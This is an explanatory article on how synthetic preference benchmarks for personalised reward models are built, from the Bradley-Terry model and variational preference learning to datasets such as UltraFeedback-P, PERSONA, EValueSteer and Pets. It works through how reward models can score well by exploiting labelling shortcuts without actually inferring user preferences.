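# Designing synthetic preference benchmarks that test reward models rather than memorised shortcuts

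## Reward models, preference pairs and shortcuts

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to reflect how much people prefer that response. Chatbot developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most reward models use one scale of quality for everybody, but a personalised reward model's scores also depend on the user. Researchers often test personalised reward models on a synthetic preference benchmark, a dataset of invented users, each with preferences that follow a rule. The model has to predict which of two responses a given user prefers.

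Generating preference labels with rules leaves patterns in the labels. If there are few users, if they disagree in only one way, or if they always rank the same few items in the same order, a model can predict the labels from these patterns and learn very little about working out what a person wants. Whether a benchmark has this fault depends on details of its construction, and understanding those details requires knowing how reward models learn.

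### Learning a reward from comparisons

The training data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses and a label that marks which response a user prefers. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which developers copy an existing language model and train the copy on labelled pairs until it can predict which of two texts people are likely to prefer. The copy needs one change so that it outputs a score instead of the next word. In the most common design, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small extra layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number.

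Nobody tells the model what that number should be. The labels only record which response won, so training needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B, with r for the reward, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function σ of the difference between the two rewards:

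$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives A a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a person will choose A about 82% of the time. Equal rewards would give 50%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

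Training then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2, if the person chose A, and −ln 0.18, or about 1.7, if they chose B. Over thousands of pairs, training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty, which widens the gap where people's choices match the model's predictions and narrows or reverses it where they do not.

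### Two users, one reward

Now suppose two users judge the same pair. The first likes detailed answers and picks A, while the second likes short ones and picks B. A preference pair that at least two users label differently is a contested pair. With the gap at 1.5, the two penalties add up to 1.90. With the gap at zero, each is ln 2, about 0.69, and the total falls to its minimum of 1.39 (own arithmetic). A single reward function therefore does best by scoring the two responses equally, even though neither user thinks they are equally good. If it scores one higher, it is right about one user and wrong about the other. More training data of the same kind will not help, because the input is the same for both users but the right answer is different.

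When two groups with opposing preferences differ in size, the reward model favours the larger group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention it. This slightly benefits the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money. If 80% of customers are well off and always prefer the answer without the grant, while the low-income customers always prefer the answer with it, the fitted reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of leaving it out. The model then predicts the preference of every well-off customer correctly and that of every low-income customer incorrectly (own arithmetic).

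Siththaranjan et al. use the term hidden context for whatever influences a label but is missing from the model's input. Here it is the identity of the person who gave the label. They prove that training with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs, which no real dataset offers. Even without those assumptions, a reward model that cannot tell users apart has to average their preferences somehow. Their remedy estimates a spread of possible rewards for each response, which can reveal that people disagree about it but does not predict which user is on which side.

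### How a personalised model infers a user

To predict that, the model needs information about the user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the user's earlier choices. Its method, variational preference learning (VPL), has become a standard point of comparison and is the running example here.

VPL has two trained parts, an encoder and a reward decoder. The encoder receives the context examples, which are labelled pairs from one user that the model is given before it predicts that user's other choices. The language experiments used at most eight context examples. A pre-trained language model first turns every prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a small network combines the two lists for each pair. An attention layer then weighs the pairs against one another and merges them into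 the user vector, a single list of numbers that summarises the user's context examples. For the GPT-2 model, the vector was 512 numbers long.

The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the vector, and the method draws the vector at random from that distribution, because a handful of choices may leave the user's preferences uncertain. If everybody agrees on every pair in the context examples, the choices don't distinguish this user from others, and the distribution should stay wide.

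The reward decoder is closer to an ordinary reward model. It takes the numerical form of a new response, attaches the user vector, and returns a reward. The same response can therefore score high for one user and low for another. The Bradley-Terry formula applies as before, with the user vector z as an additional input, and both parts train together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

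in the notation of Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lightly condensed. Here h is a user, D_h is that user's set of labelled pairs, y_w and y_l are the preferred and the rejected response, and q is the distribution that the encoder produces. The first term rewards correct prediction of the user's choices. The second is a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution has moved from a fixed bell curve p(z) that is the same for everybody. The penalty discourages the encoder from packing accidental details of the training data into the vector, and β sets its weight.

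Poddar and colleagues list the penalty's weight, β, as 0.0001 for one of their two language datasets and exactly 0 for the other, so in the second case the model simply maximised the fit to the labels. The first term doesn't require the vector to describe a person, only to help predict the labels in this dataset. Kim and Kim report that VPL can also undergo posterior collapse, a training failure in which the user vector carries no information and the model scores responses the same way for every user.

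### Why the users are invented

The only extra requirement of VPL, compared with ordinary reward modelling, is several labels known to come from the same person. A test of personalisation also needs different people to disagree often enough to affect the score. Poddar and colleagues give the lack of such data as a key limitation of their work, writing that realistic preference datasets from diverse users "do not yet exist at scale". They therefore built their own, and they note that earlier work on personalised RLHF had done the same.

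The important words are "at scale", because PRISM, a collection of conversations between chat models and people around the world who rated the replies, was already out, and their paper cites it. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) gives PRISM's size as about 1,400 users and 57,900 preference pairs. It also uses a second human dataset, COMMUNITY, whose balanced English portion has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs. That is roughly 41 pairs per user in PRISM and 178 in COMMUNITY (own arithmetic). These amounts are useful and make the case for invented users weaker than it was in 2024, but a program can label far more pairs in an afternoon.

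The practice continues. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) find that existing benchmarks still lack rich preferences tied to particular users. Their benchmark starts from real people's questions and a list of what each person wanted from an answer. A language model was then instructed to write one response that satisfied the list and one that avoided it. Because the benchmark has only one question per user, Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods such as VPL that expect several labelled pairs from each person.

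Invented users also give researchers knowledge and control that no amount of human data would. Researchers know the right answer because they wrote the rule behind each label, and they can create as many users and contested pairs as the experiment needs and vary one thing at a time. However, a model may learn that rule instead of the intended ability.

### What accuracy counts

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs they kept out of training. Accuracy is the percentage of these pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher than the other. Ma and colleagues count a tie as an error. For a personalised model, each pair comes with a user, and the model computes both scores with that user's vector.

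Guessing yields 50% accuracy on preference pairs, but 25% when there are four responses and one is correct, as for most prompts in *RewardBench 2* (2025). According to Lambert and colleagues, scores on older human test sets top out somewhere between 60 and 70% because annotators disagree. Labels that come from a noiseless rule have no such limit, so a score near 100% is possible, but it would be a mistake to interpret it like a score on human labels.

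Accuracy also discards the size of the gap, so a reward difference of 0.01 earns the same credit as a difference of 5. More importantly, it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. In the main evaluation on Personalized RewardBench, general-purpose reward models received no information about the user, yet the best of them reached 75.94% in one of the three subject areas. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what individuals want and what nearly everyone wants. That explanation is sensible, and it means a model can earn a good part of its score on a personalisation benchmark without any personalisation.

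### Shortcuts and the two kinds of memorising

A shortcut here is a rule that predicts a benchmark's labels without using the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gives a toy example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

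People often describe this kind of failure as memorising, and the word covers two things that a benchmark designer has to keep apart.

A reward model can memorise individual training pairs, so that it gets a pair right because it saw that pair in training. To measure this, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, with each pair present in 20 subsets and absent from 5. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability the model gives to the correct label when the pair is in training, minus the average when it is absent. If those averages were 0.95 and 0.60 (invented numbers), the score would be 0.35. An ordinary train-test split guards against this kind of memorisation, because a model that has only stored its training pairs does badly on randomly held-out pairs.

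The model may instead exploit a regularity of the whole dataset, as the network did with the stars and moons. A random split does not protect against this, because the regularity appears in both the training and test sets. The measure that Verhoeven and colleagues use would not detect it either. A rule that holds across the dataset might give 0.95 whether or not the pair was in training, so the memorisation score would be zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends a single pass over the training data to avoid overfitting, but this too addresses memorised pairs. One pass is enough to learn a regularity, because it recurs with every new pair.

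A single dataset can allow a model both to memorise individual items and to learn shortcuts that work across many items. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a widely used fake-news collection and found that 19.4% of the articles in a naive test split also appeared word for word in the training data, where a classifier could memorise them. Removing the duplicates, the topic labels and the name of the news agency that had supplied all the genuine articles lowered the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The remaining signal was mostly the publishers' house style, which differed between true and false articles throughout the collection. On a separately built collection of political claims, the same classifier ranked true and false statements hardly better than chance. News articles are not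 preference pairs, and the effects may differ in size, but a model can learn this kind of shortcut whatever the subject.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, whose responses come from 21 language models, and found that the reward models had come to favour the style of some of these language models over others. The reward models memorised the training pairs that went against this preference, and their predictions on unseen pairs followed it. The preference persisted even though the researchers had split the training and test data by user, which is stricter than a random split.

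In a synthetic benchmark, the regularity can be the labelling rule itself. In Pets, a small dataset by Poddar and colleagues, two kinds of user each rank four animals in a set order. A model that had stored both orders and could tell the users apart would be right about every held-out pair. That is a fair solution if the task is to recognise which of two known users is choosing, but a shortcut if the score is supposed to show that the model can learn the tastes of someone new. Poddar and colleagues checked that VPL uses its context examples. When they flipped half of the labels in them, so that the examples no longer carried any information about the user, accuracy dropped to that of an ordinary reward model. However, a model that used its context only to choose between two stored orders would show the same drop, so this check cannot rule out the shortcut.

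## How synthetic preference datasets are built

Pets has a single prompt, four animals and two kinds of user. Larger synthetic datasets call for the same decisions, and researchers usually take them in this order:

1. Choose the prompts. The researcher decides whether any question will do, or only questions on which people are likely to disagree.
2. Obtain the responses. They can come from an existing dataset, from several language models, or from one model with instructions to write a particular kind of answer.
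3. Define the users. This step fixes how many there are and the axes of disagreement, meaning the properties of responses, such as honesty or length, on which the users differ.
4. Label the pairs. A rule takes a user and a pair and returns the preferred response. The researcher also decides whether to add noise and what to do about ties.
5. Filter the pairs. Pairs on which everyone agrees carry no information about who is choosing, so the researcher decides whether to keep them.
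6. Choose the context examples. The decision is how many labelled pairs the model sees from each user, and which pairs are eligible.
7. Split the data. The test set can hold back pairs, prompts, users, or several of these at once.

The second and third steps can happen in either order. Some researchers collect the responses first and have every user label the same pairs, so they can count the pairs that users disagree on. Others start with a user and have a language model write responses for that user. Each pair then has a label from only one user, so nobody knows which response a different user would have picked.

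### Scores on separate attributes

Poddar and colleagues built UltraFeedback-P from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses in which every response has separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They invented one user for each attribute, who prefers whichever response scores higher on that attribute and ignores the other three. UF-P-4 includes all four users, and the smaller UF-P-2 includes only the helpfulness and honesty users.

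Suppose a prompt asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Response A gives a firm number of days and some tips on storage. Response B is shorter and admits that official advice varies. The scores, invented here and out of five, might look like this:

| Attribute | Response A | Response B | Choice of the user who follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5 | 3 | A |
| Honesty | 3 | 5 | B |
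| Instruction-following | 4 | 4 | tie |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 4 | B |

The helpfulness user picks A and the honesty user picks B, so the pair is contested. Averaging each response's four scores would hide this disagreement, because B would win 4.0 to 3.75 for both users (own calculation).

UF-P-2 would keep this pair. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the two users agreed or had no clear preference, which left about 4,000 of the 64,000 pairs they count in the original. Each user labels all the remaining pairs. For UF-P-4, they first removed the pairs on which all four users agreed, then removed from each user's set the pairs that tied on that user's attribute. This left about 7,500 pairs per user. The rice pair would pass the first filter and drop out of only the instruction-following user's set. The model receives eight context examples per prediction in UF-P-2 and between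 two and eight in UF-P-4, all from a small fixed pool.

This method takes little work because the scores already exist. The prompts and responses are realistic, but the simulated users are less so. A real person who values honesty usually still wants an answer, whereas the simulated honesty user would prefer an honest non-answer to a useful reply with one overconfident sentence.

Poddar and colleagues released the scripts that generate both versions, and other researchers have since altered the design. In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) simulated many users with few labels each, as a real chatbot would have. They created 10,000 users and a pool of 25,993 pairs, and had each user label 8 pairs in the two-attribute version and 16 in the four-attribute version. In a variant, the number of labels varied from user to user around the same average. The 10,000 users still fall into two or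 four user groups, whose members share one labelling rule and therefore label every pair alike, apart from any added noise. Two members of the honesty group, for example, differ only in which pairs they labelled.

More attributes give more distinct users. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, replaced UltraFeedback's scores with 13 properties that a program can compute from the text, such as the length of a response, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. A user likes or dislikes each property, so the user is a list ω of 13 entries, each +1 or −1. If φ is the corresponding list of measurements for a response, the user prefers response y to y′ when

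$$\sum_{i=1}^{13} \omega_i\,\phi_i(x,y) \;>\; \sum_{i=1}^{13} \omega_i\,\phi_i(x,y')$$

There are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible lists. The researchers controlled how much users disagree by setting p, the probability that a user likes any given property. At p = 0.5, two random users differ on an average of 6.5 of the 13 properties, compared with 2.3 at p = 0.9 (own arithmetic). The test used 500 users who did not appear in the training data.

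Barreto and colleagues point out that even their subtler properties are unambiguous and quick to compute, unlike scores from a language model. These properties are also not inherently good or bad, so a user who dislikes adverbs is as plausible as one who likes them. However, the resulting preferences are mostly about the surface of the text. A model that does well has shown that it can infer an unfamiliar mixture of simple tastes from a few choices, but not that it can recognise a taste for, say, tact.

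### Reward models as users

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonalLLM* that simple attributes such as length miss much of what people differ on, and that using race or gender as a proxy for taste is reductive. They instead took their simulated users' preferences from ten existing reward models.

Zollo and colleagues began with 37,919 open-ended prompts from four public datasets, removed the very long ones and drew 10,402 at random. For each prompt they collected eight responses from strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Many alignment datasets pair a good answer with a visibly bad one, and nearly everyone prefers the good one. The researchers expected choices among eight good answers to depend more on taste. Eight responses make 28 pairs per prompt, or about 291,000 pairs overall (own arithmetic), and every simulated user can label them all.

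All ten reward models scored every response. The reward for user i is a weighted sum of those scores,

$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^{(i)}\, \mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

where the ten weights are non-negative and sum to one. To see how the weights produce disagreement, take two reward models and invented scores. The first gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, while the second gives them 0 and 3. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a reward of 1.6 for A and 1.4 for B, and prefers A. Change the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, and the rewards become 1.4 and 1.6, so the user prefers B. If all ten reward models score A above B, however, so does every possible user. Mixing can only spread the disagreement that the reward models already have.

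The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. A higher value of its parameter α makes the shares more even and the users more alike. Zollo and colleagues tried the low values 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. If one draws a reward model twice at random in proportion to a user's weights, the chance of getting the same one both times is (1 + α)/(1 + 10α) on average, which is 92% for α = 0.01, 70% for 0.05 and 55% for 0.1 (own arithmetic). A population of 1,000 users at the lowest setting is therefore close to ten user groups with slight variations. Zollo and colleagues themselves warn that users cluster tightly around the ten reward models when α is too low.

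To test whether the simulated users disagree, populations of 1,000 chose among the eight responses to each test prompt. One response won a majority for only about half of the prompts, and for roughly 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight responses were at least one user's favourite. In the same test with users defined by short written personas, one response won a majority for close to 90% of prompts. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a single reward model scored the responses for all 1,000 personas. A reward model whose scores depend little on the persona in its prompt would produce the same uniformity whatever the personas were like. The variation across prompts is more reassuring, because users disagreed more about prompts with words like "imagine" and "poem" than about those that began with "who" or "when".

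Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely resemble people. They compare their dataset with ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that requires models to tell 120 breeds of dog apart. That task is unrealistic, but it was hard enough that methods that did better on it also did better in real applications. The analogy is reasonable as long as the preference dataset is hard for the right reason, which its size alone can't guarantee.

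Barreto and colleagues also used this dataset, but treated each of the ten reward models as a separate user, without mixing them. They note that such models tend to agree considerably because each learned from human labels pooled across many people. They therefore removed every example on which two or fewer of the ten disagreed with the majority.

### Role-played personas

A written description of a person can cover more than a list of weights. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 1,586 such descriptions. The researchers sampled basic facts from individual records in a United States census survey, so that the profiles would roughly match the country's population, then added personality scores, values and quirks. GPT-4 filled in open-ended details such as lifestyle and helped remove contradictory profiles, about 8.5% of the total.

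Castricato and colleagues took their prompts from PRISM. They removed those without a question mark or with fewer than five words, and used GPT-4 to discard questions unlikely to divide opinion, which reduced 8,011 prompts to 3,868. People in PRISM chose their own topics, so a model trained on such data might learn to link a topic with the kind of person who usually raises it. The researchers removed this shortcut by matching prompts to personas at random.

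For each match of persona and question, GPT-4 first answered the question without seeing the persona. It then received the persona and rewrote its answer to reflect that person's values. Castricato and colleagues label the rewritten answer as preferred, on the assumption that the persona always prefers it. Each persona has 200 pairs: 100 for training, 50 for testing on prompts from the training pool and 50 for testing on prompts held out entirely. The dataset has 317,200 pairs in total, but each compares a general answer with one written for a single persona, so it does not record how the other 1,585 personas would have labelled that pair.

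When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time. This is a modest check, since GPT-4 had also written both answers. In a second check, 80 people imitated 20 of the personas and chose between answers. Their agreement with GPT-4 was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 evidently interprets a profile much as people do, but neither check shows whether someone who actually fits the profile would make the same choices.

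The main argument for personas is that they can be reused. Anyone can prompt a language model to play the same 1,586 personas each time a new model needs evaluating, whereas the people who rated conversations for PRISM can't return to judge every new model's output.

A profile may also contain too little detail to show which response a person would prefer. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu et al., 2026) gives the example of a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals. This description doesn't show whether she would rather start a career in digital marketing by freelancing for small organisations or by running her own website. The paper's procedure repeatedly adds details, such as her liking for hands-on experience and local communities, until the persona implies a clear preference. To make the responses differ in substance, the researchers have a model list several points of view on a question,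 then write an answer from each. For a question about a weekend in San Francisco, these included museums, a hike and a ten-course dinner.

Singh and colleagues generated over a million preferences in this way and tested on up to 1,500 synthetic users. In a controlled study with real people, responses from their personalised model beat those from an unpersonalised one 70% of the time. This is good evidence that training on invented users can help real ones, but it doesn't show that a benchmark of invented users ranks reward models correctly. Invented users whose descriptions are expanded until every choice is clear are also more decisive than most people.

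### Responses written to order

Researchers who want to know exactly how two responses differ can have a language model write the difference in. *Personalized Soups* (2023) introduced P-SOUPS, a method that trains a separate language model for each preference and merges the models' parameters to suit a user. The preferences lie on three two-sided dimensions: the expertise an answer assumes, how much information it gives, and whether its tone is friendly. Choosing one side of each dimension gives eight kinds of user. P-SOUPS needs six models, one per side, instead of eight, one per kind of user. With ten dimensions, it would need 20 models instead of 1,024 (own arithmetic).

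*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025; also written EValueSteer) took the idea further by varying values and style independently. The values come from the World Values Survey, an international poll with about 94,000 respondents in the wave used. They lie on two axes: traditional against secular-rational, and survival, which gives priority to security, against self-expression. The paper counts the ends of these axes as four dimensions. Ghate, Liu and colleagues selected 18 distinct combinations of values from the respondents. Style has four axes with two levels each: verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or unconfident, and warm or cold. Combining the resulting 16 style profiles with the 18 value profiles gives 288 users.

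The text comes from 24 prompts, each linked to a survey statement. For a prompt about family, GPT-4o might write one answer that treats family as central to life and another that does not, without quoting the survey. It then rewrites the answers in the 16 styles. Each user has six kinds of pair for each prompt and style axis. Four contrast opposing values, in matching or different styles, and the other two express the same value in different styles.

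The labelling rule must specify which answer is correct when a user's values and style preferences conflict. Suppose a user holds traditional values and likes concise answers, and the choice is between a long traditional answer and a short secular one. By convention, the long answer is correct unless the instructions give style priority, though a real person in a hurry might well choose the short one.

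The dataset contains 165,888 preference pairs, one for every combination of 288 users, 24 prompts, four style axes and six kinds of pair. The total is large, but all of the pairs use the same 24 prompts, and each user accounts for 576 pairs (own arithmetic).

A major advantage of synthetic datasets is that researchers can control their contents. Ghate and colleagues balanced the pairs so that a model with no information about the user should score 50%. Human reviewers judged an average of 98.6% of a sample of the generated data valid. The models receive a written profile of the user instead of context examples. With the complete profile of around 200 value statements and four style preferences, the best model chose correctly less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. However, Ghate and colleagues had kept only the conversations on which GPT-4.1 made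 no mistakes under that same condition, which ensures that the text contains the intended signals but also pushes the upper limit on accuracy close to 100%.

### Rubrics from individual users

The users in these datasets share a set of dimensions, or at least a procedure for inventing them. Personalized RewardBench (Ma et al.) instead uses each person's own list of wishes as the rubric, so the label is decided before either response is written. Each item also includes a profile of the user.

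Such a rubric can include a criterion that no designer would have listed as an axis, and it ties the invented responses to a real user's need. It also makes users hard to compare, because each has only one question, so two people never label the same pair and the researcher can't vary one axis while holding the others fixed.

Ma and colleagues used the reward models to select responses and to train language models, and compared the resulting rankings with those on the benchmark. The other datasets here lack this test. Even when the pairs are artificial, a benchmark score is more useful if it predicts which reward model will work better in practice.

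### Users as points in space

A synthetic preference dataset can leave out language altogether. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) tests its method on a simulation in which both responses and users are points. The simulation uses the ideal point model from psychology, in which each user has a favourite point and prefers whichever of two items is nearer to it.

The simulation draws items at random from a bell-shaped distribution in 16 dimensions. It then draws between two and four prototypes, which are typical ideal points a minimum distance apart. In the partition setting, every user sits exactly on a prototype, so there are as many user groups as prototypes. In the mixture setting, a user can be anywhere between them, and the ideal point is

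$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(i)}\, p_k, \qquad w_k^{(i)} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(i)} = 1$$

where p₁ to p_K are the prototypes. The rule measures distance after a linear transformation of the space, f, which the model has to learn. The user prefers item x to item x′ when

$$\lVert f(x) - f(a_i)\rVert < \lVert f(x') - f(a_i)\rVert$$

A two-dimensional example, without the transformation, shows the effect of mixing. The prototypes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), item A is at (0.8, 0.1), and item B is at (0.2, 0.9). A user on the first prototype is 0.22 from A and 1.20 from B, and so prefers A. The distances are reversed for a user on the second prototype, who prefers B. Mixing also allows users between the prototypes, which a partition does not. Such a user prefers A if the weight on the first prototype is above 0.5, and B if it is below (own arithmetic). The preference would switch at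 a different weight for a different pair of items, so enough pairs can distinguish users who are close together.

The number of dimensions can overstate how many ways users differ. With two prototypes, every mixed user lies on the straight line between them, even in a 16-dimensional space, so users differ along only one axis. Three prototypes give two axes and four give three (own arithmetic).

Chen and colleagues know every simulated user's position, so they can check whether a method recovers the true ideal points and the true number of prototypes, which no dataset of text allows. Their own method assumes that users are mixtures of prototypes and judge by distance, and the simulation generates users in the same way. Good results therefore show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but provide little evidence about whether human preferences fit those assumptions.

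They also built a version with text, in which each user has one interest, such as art or mathematics, and says yes to statements that fit it and no to the rest. It has 10,000 users per interest but at most six interests, so it has far more users than user groups, as does Choi and colleagues' dataset.

### The datasets side by side

In the table, users count as distinct if they follow different labelling rules or, where a dataset has no shared rule, if they have different descriptions.

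| Dataset | Distinct users | Axes of disagreement | Source of responses | Labelling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 2 | Helpfulness against honesty | UltraFeedback | Higher score on the user's attribute |
| UF-P-4 | 4 | Four attributes | UltraFeedback | Higher score on the user's attribute |
| UltraFeedback-P as rebuilt by Choi and colleagues | 2 or 4, among 10,000 nominal users | As in UF-P-2 or UF-P-4 | UltraFeedback | Follows the user's group |
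| Computed properties, by Barreto and colleagues | Up to 8,192 | 13 properties of the text | UltraFeedback | Higher sum of liked minus disliked properties |
| PersonalLLM | No fixed limit; 1,000 in the published analysis | Weights on ten reward models | Eight language models | Higher weighted reward |
| PERSONA | 1,586 | No fixed list | GPT-4, before and after seeing the persona | The rewritten answer wins |
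| P-SOUPS | 8 | Three two-sided dimensions | Written to order | Fit to the user's side of each dimension |
| EValueSteer | 288 | Two for values, four for style | GPT-4o, to order | Value first, then style, unless style has priority |
| Personalized RewardBench | One per question | A separate rubric for each user | Written to follow or violate the rubric | The response that follows the rubric wins |
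| PAL simulation, mixture setting | 100 to 200 | One to three | Random points, no text | The nearer item wins |

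## Fixed item rankings

Some synthetic datasets define each user by a fixed item ranking, which orders a small, closed list of items and determines all of the user's labels. The simplest example is Pets, a dataset by Poddar and colleagues that covers four animals and can be solved with a six-row table. Researchers still use it to compare methods, and readers can easily misread the results if they don't know how easy the dataset is to solve.

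### The whole dataset in one table

The prompt in Pets is always a request to talk about one kind of pet. Each response is a single sentence about birds, cats, dogs or rabbits, and GPT-4 wrote 100 for each animal. To make a preference pair, Poddar and colleagues chose two different animals at random and a sentence about each. One example pairs a sentence about how cats vocalise with one about how birds behave in flocks, and the bird sentence wins because everyone in Pets likes birds best.

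The two user groups both rank birds first and rabbits last, but the dog group prefers dogs to cats and the cat group prefers the reverse. Preferences depend only on the animal, so both groups always prefer a dull sentence about birds to a charming one about dogs.

| Animals compared | Dog group prefers | Cat group prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and dogs | Birds | Birds |
| Birds and cats | Birds | Birds |
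| Birds and rabbits | Birds | Birds |
| Dogs and rabbits | Dogs | Dogs |
| Cats and rabbits | Cats | Cats |
| Dogs and cats | Dogs | Cats |

These six rows determine every label in the dataset. A model only has to recognise which animal each sentence is about and pick the right column. A reward function that matches the table could give 2 to any bird sentence, −2 to any rabbit sentence, s to any dog sentence and −s to any cat sentence, where s is 1 for the dog group and −1 for the cat group. The model then needs to learn only s about the user, and any one context example is enough to determine it because they all compare dogs with cats.

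Recognising the animal is easy, since the sentences in the published example name it. A model may not even need to do that. The sentences can form 60,000 pairs about different animals, but there are only 400 sentences (own arithmetic), and Poddar and colleagues don't mention reserving any for the test. If they reserved none, a model could memorise the right animal for each sentence without understanding the sentence.

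Four animals can be ranked in 24 ways, but Pets contains only two of these rankings. Identifying one of 24 equally likely rankings takes about 4.6 bits of information, while identifying one of the two in Pets takes at most one bit (the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question). Two users with randomly drawn rankings would disagree on three of the six animal pairs on average, whereas a dog person and a cat person in Pets disagree on one (own arithmetic).

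### What a model can score without knowing the user

A user-blind baseline is a reward model that ignores who the user is, and researchers use it to show how much of a score needs no personalisation. On Pets it can do very well. Suppose all six animal pairs are equally common in the test data. A user-blind model can get the five uncontested ones right every time. For dogs against cats, its best policy is always to side with the larger group, which makes it right for that group's share of the labels, m. Its accuracy is therefore

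$$\frac{5}{6} + \frac{m}{6}$$

This comes to 91.7% if the groups are equal and 95.0% if the larger group supplies 70% of the labels (own arithmetic).

Poddar and colleagues report 94.92% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model built on GPT-2. Solving the formula for m gives 69.5%. They write that their datasets are imbalanced and that the baselines can gain by fitting the majority, but they don't give the group sizes or the frequency of each animal pair in their appendix or in the instructions published with their code.

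Uneven groups are not the only possible explanation. If c is the share of contested pairs in the test data, the formula becomes

$$1 - c\,(1-m)$$

and two equal groups would also produce 94.92% if only about 10% of the pairs compared dogs with cats, instead of one in six (own arithmetic).

A second version of Pets, which contains only the dog-and-cat pairs, helps to decide between the two explanations. On this version, a user-blind model cannot score above m except by luck. Poddar and colleagues also tested distributional preference learning (DPL), another user-blind method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues. It scored 70.62% on the contested pairs and 95% on the full dataset. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a c of 17%, almost exactly one in six (own arithmetic). Most likely, all the animal pairs were about equally common and one group supplied around 70% of the labels. Anyone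 could check this by counting them in the released data.

The formula also implies that a perfect personalised model can beat the best user-blind one by at most (1 − m)/6 on the full dataset, which is 8.3 percentage points for equal groups and 5 for a 70/30 split (own arithmetic). In 2024, VPL scored 100% on both the full dataset and the contested pairs alone. It led the Bradley-Terry model by 36.73 points on the contested pairs but by only 5.08 on the full dataset, although telling the users apart was equally hard in both.

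### Results since 2024

Nam, Wan and colleagues later reran Pets with newer language models in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), as did Kim and Kim in 2026. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Year | Language model | Animal pairs | Bradley-Terry | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
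| 2024 | GPT-2 | All six | 94.92 | 95.00 | 100 |
| 2024 | GPT-2 | Dogs and cats only | 63.27 | 70.62 | 100 |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Probably dogs and cats only | 44.15 | 46.20 | 100 |
| 2026 | Llama-3.2-3B | Probably dogs and cats only | 57.48 | 62.02 | 99.67 |
| 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | Probably dogs and cats only | 60.74 | 61.03 | 75.33 |

The claim marked "probably" is inferred from the scores. A model that gets the five uncontested pairs right scores at least 83.3% on the full dataset, and the later Bradley-Terry scores are far below that. Nam and colleagues do state that half of their users prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so a model with no information about the user would perform at chance. Their score of 44.15% has a 95% interval of about seven points on either side, so it is compatible with 50%.

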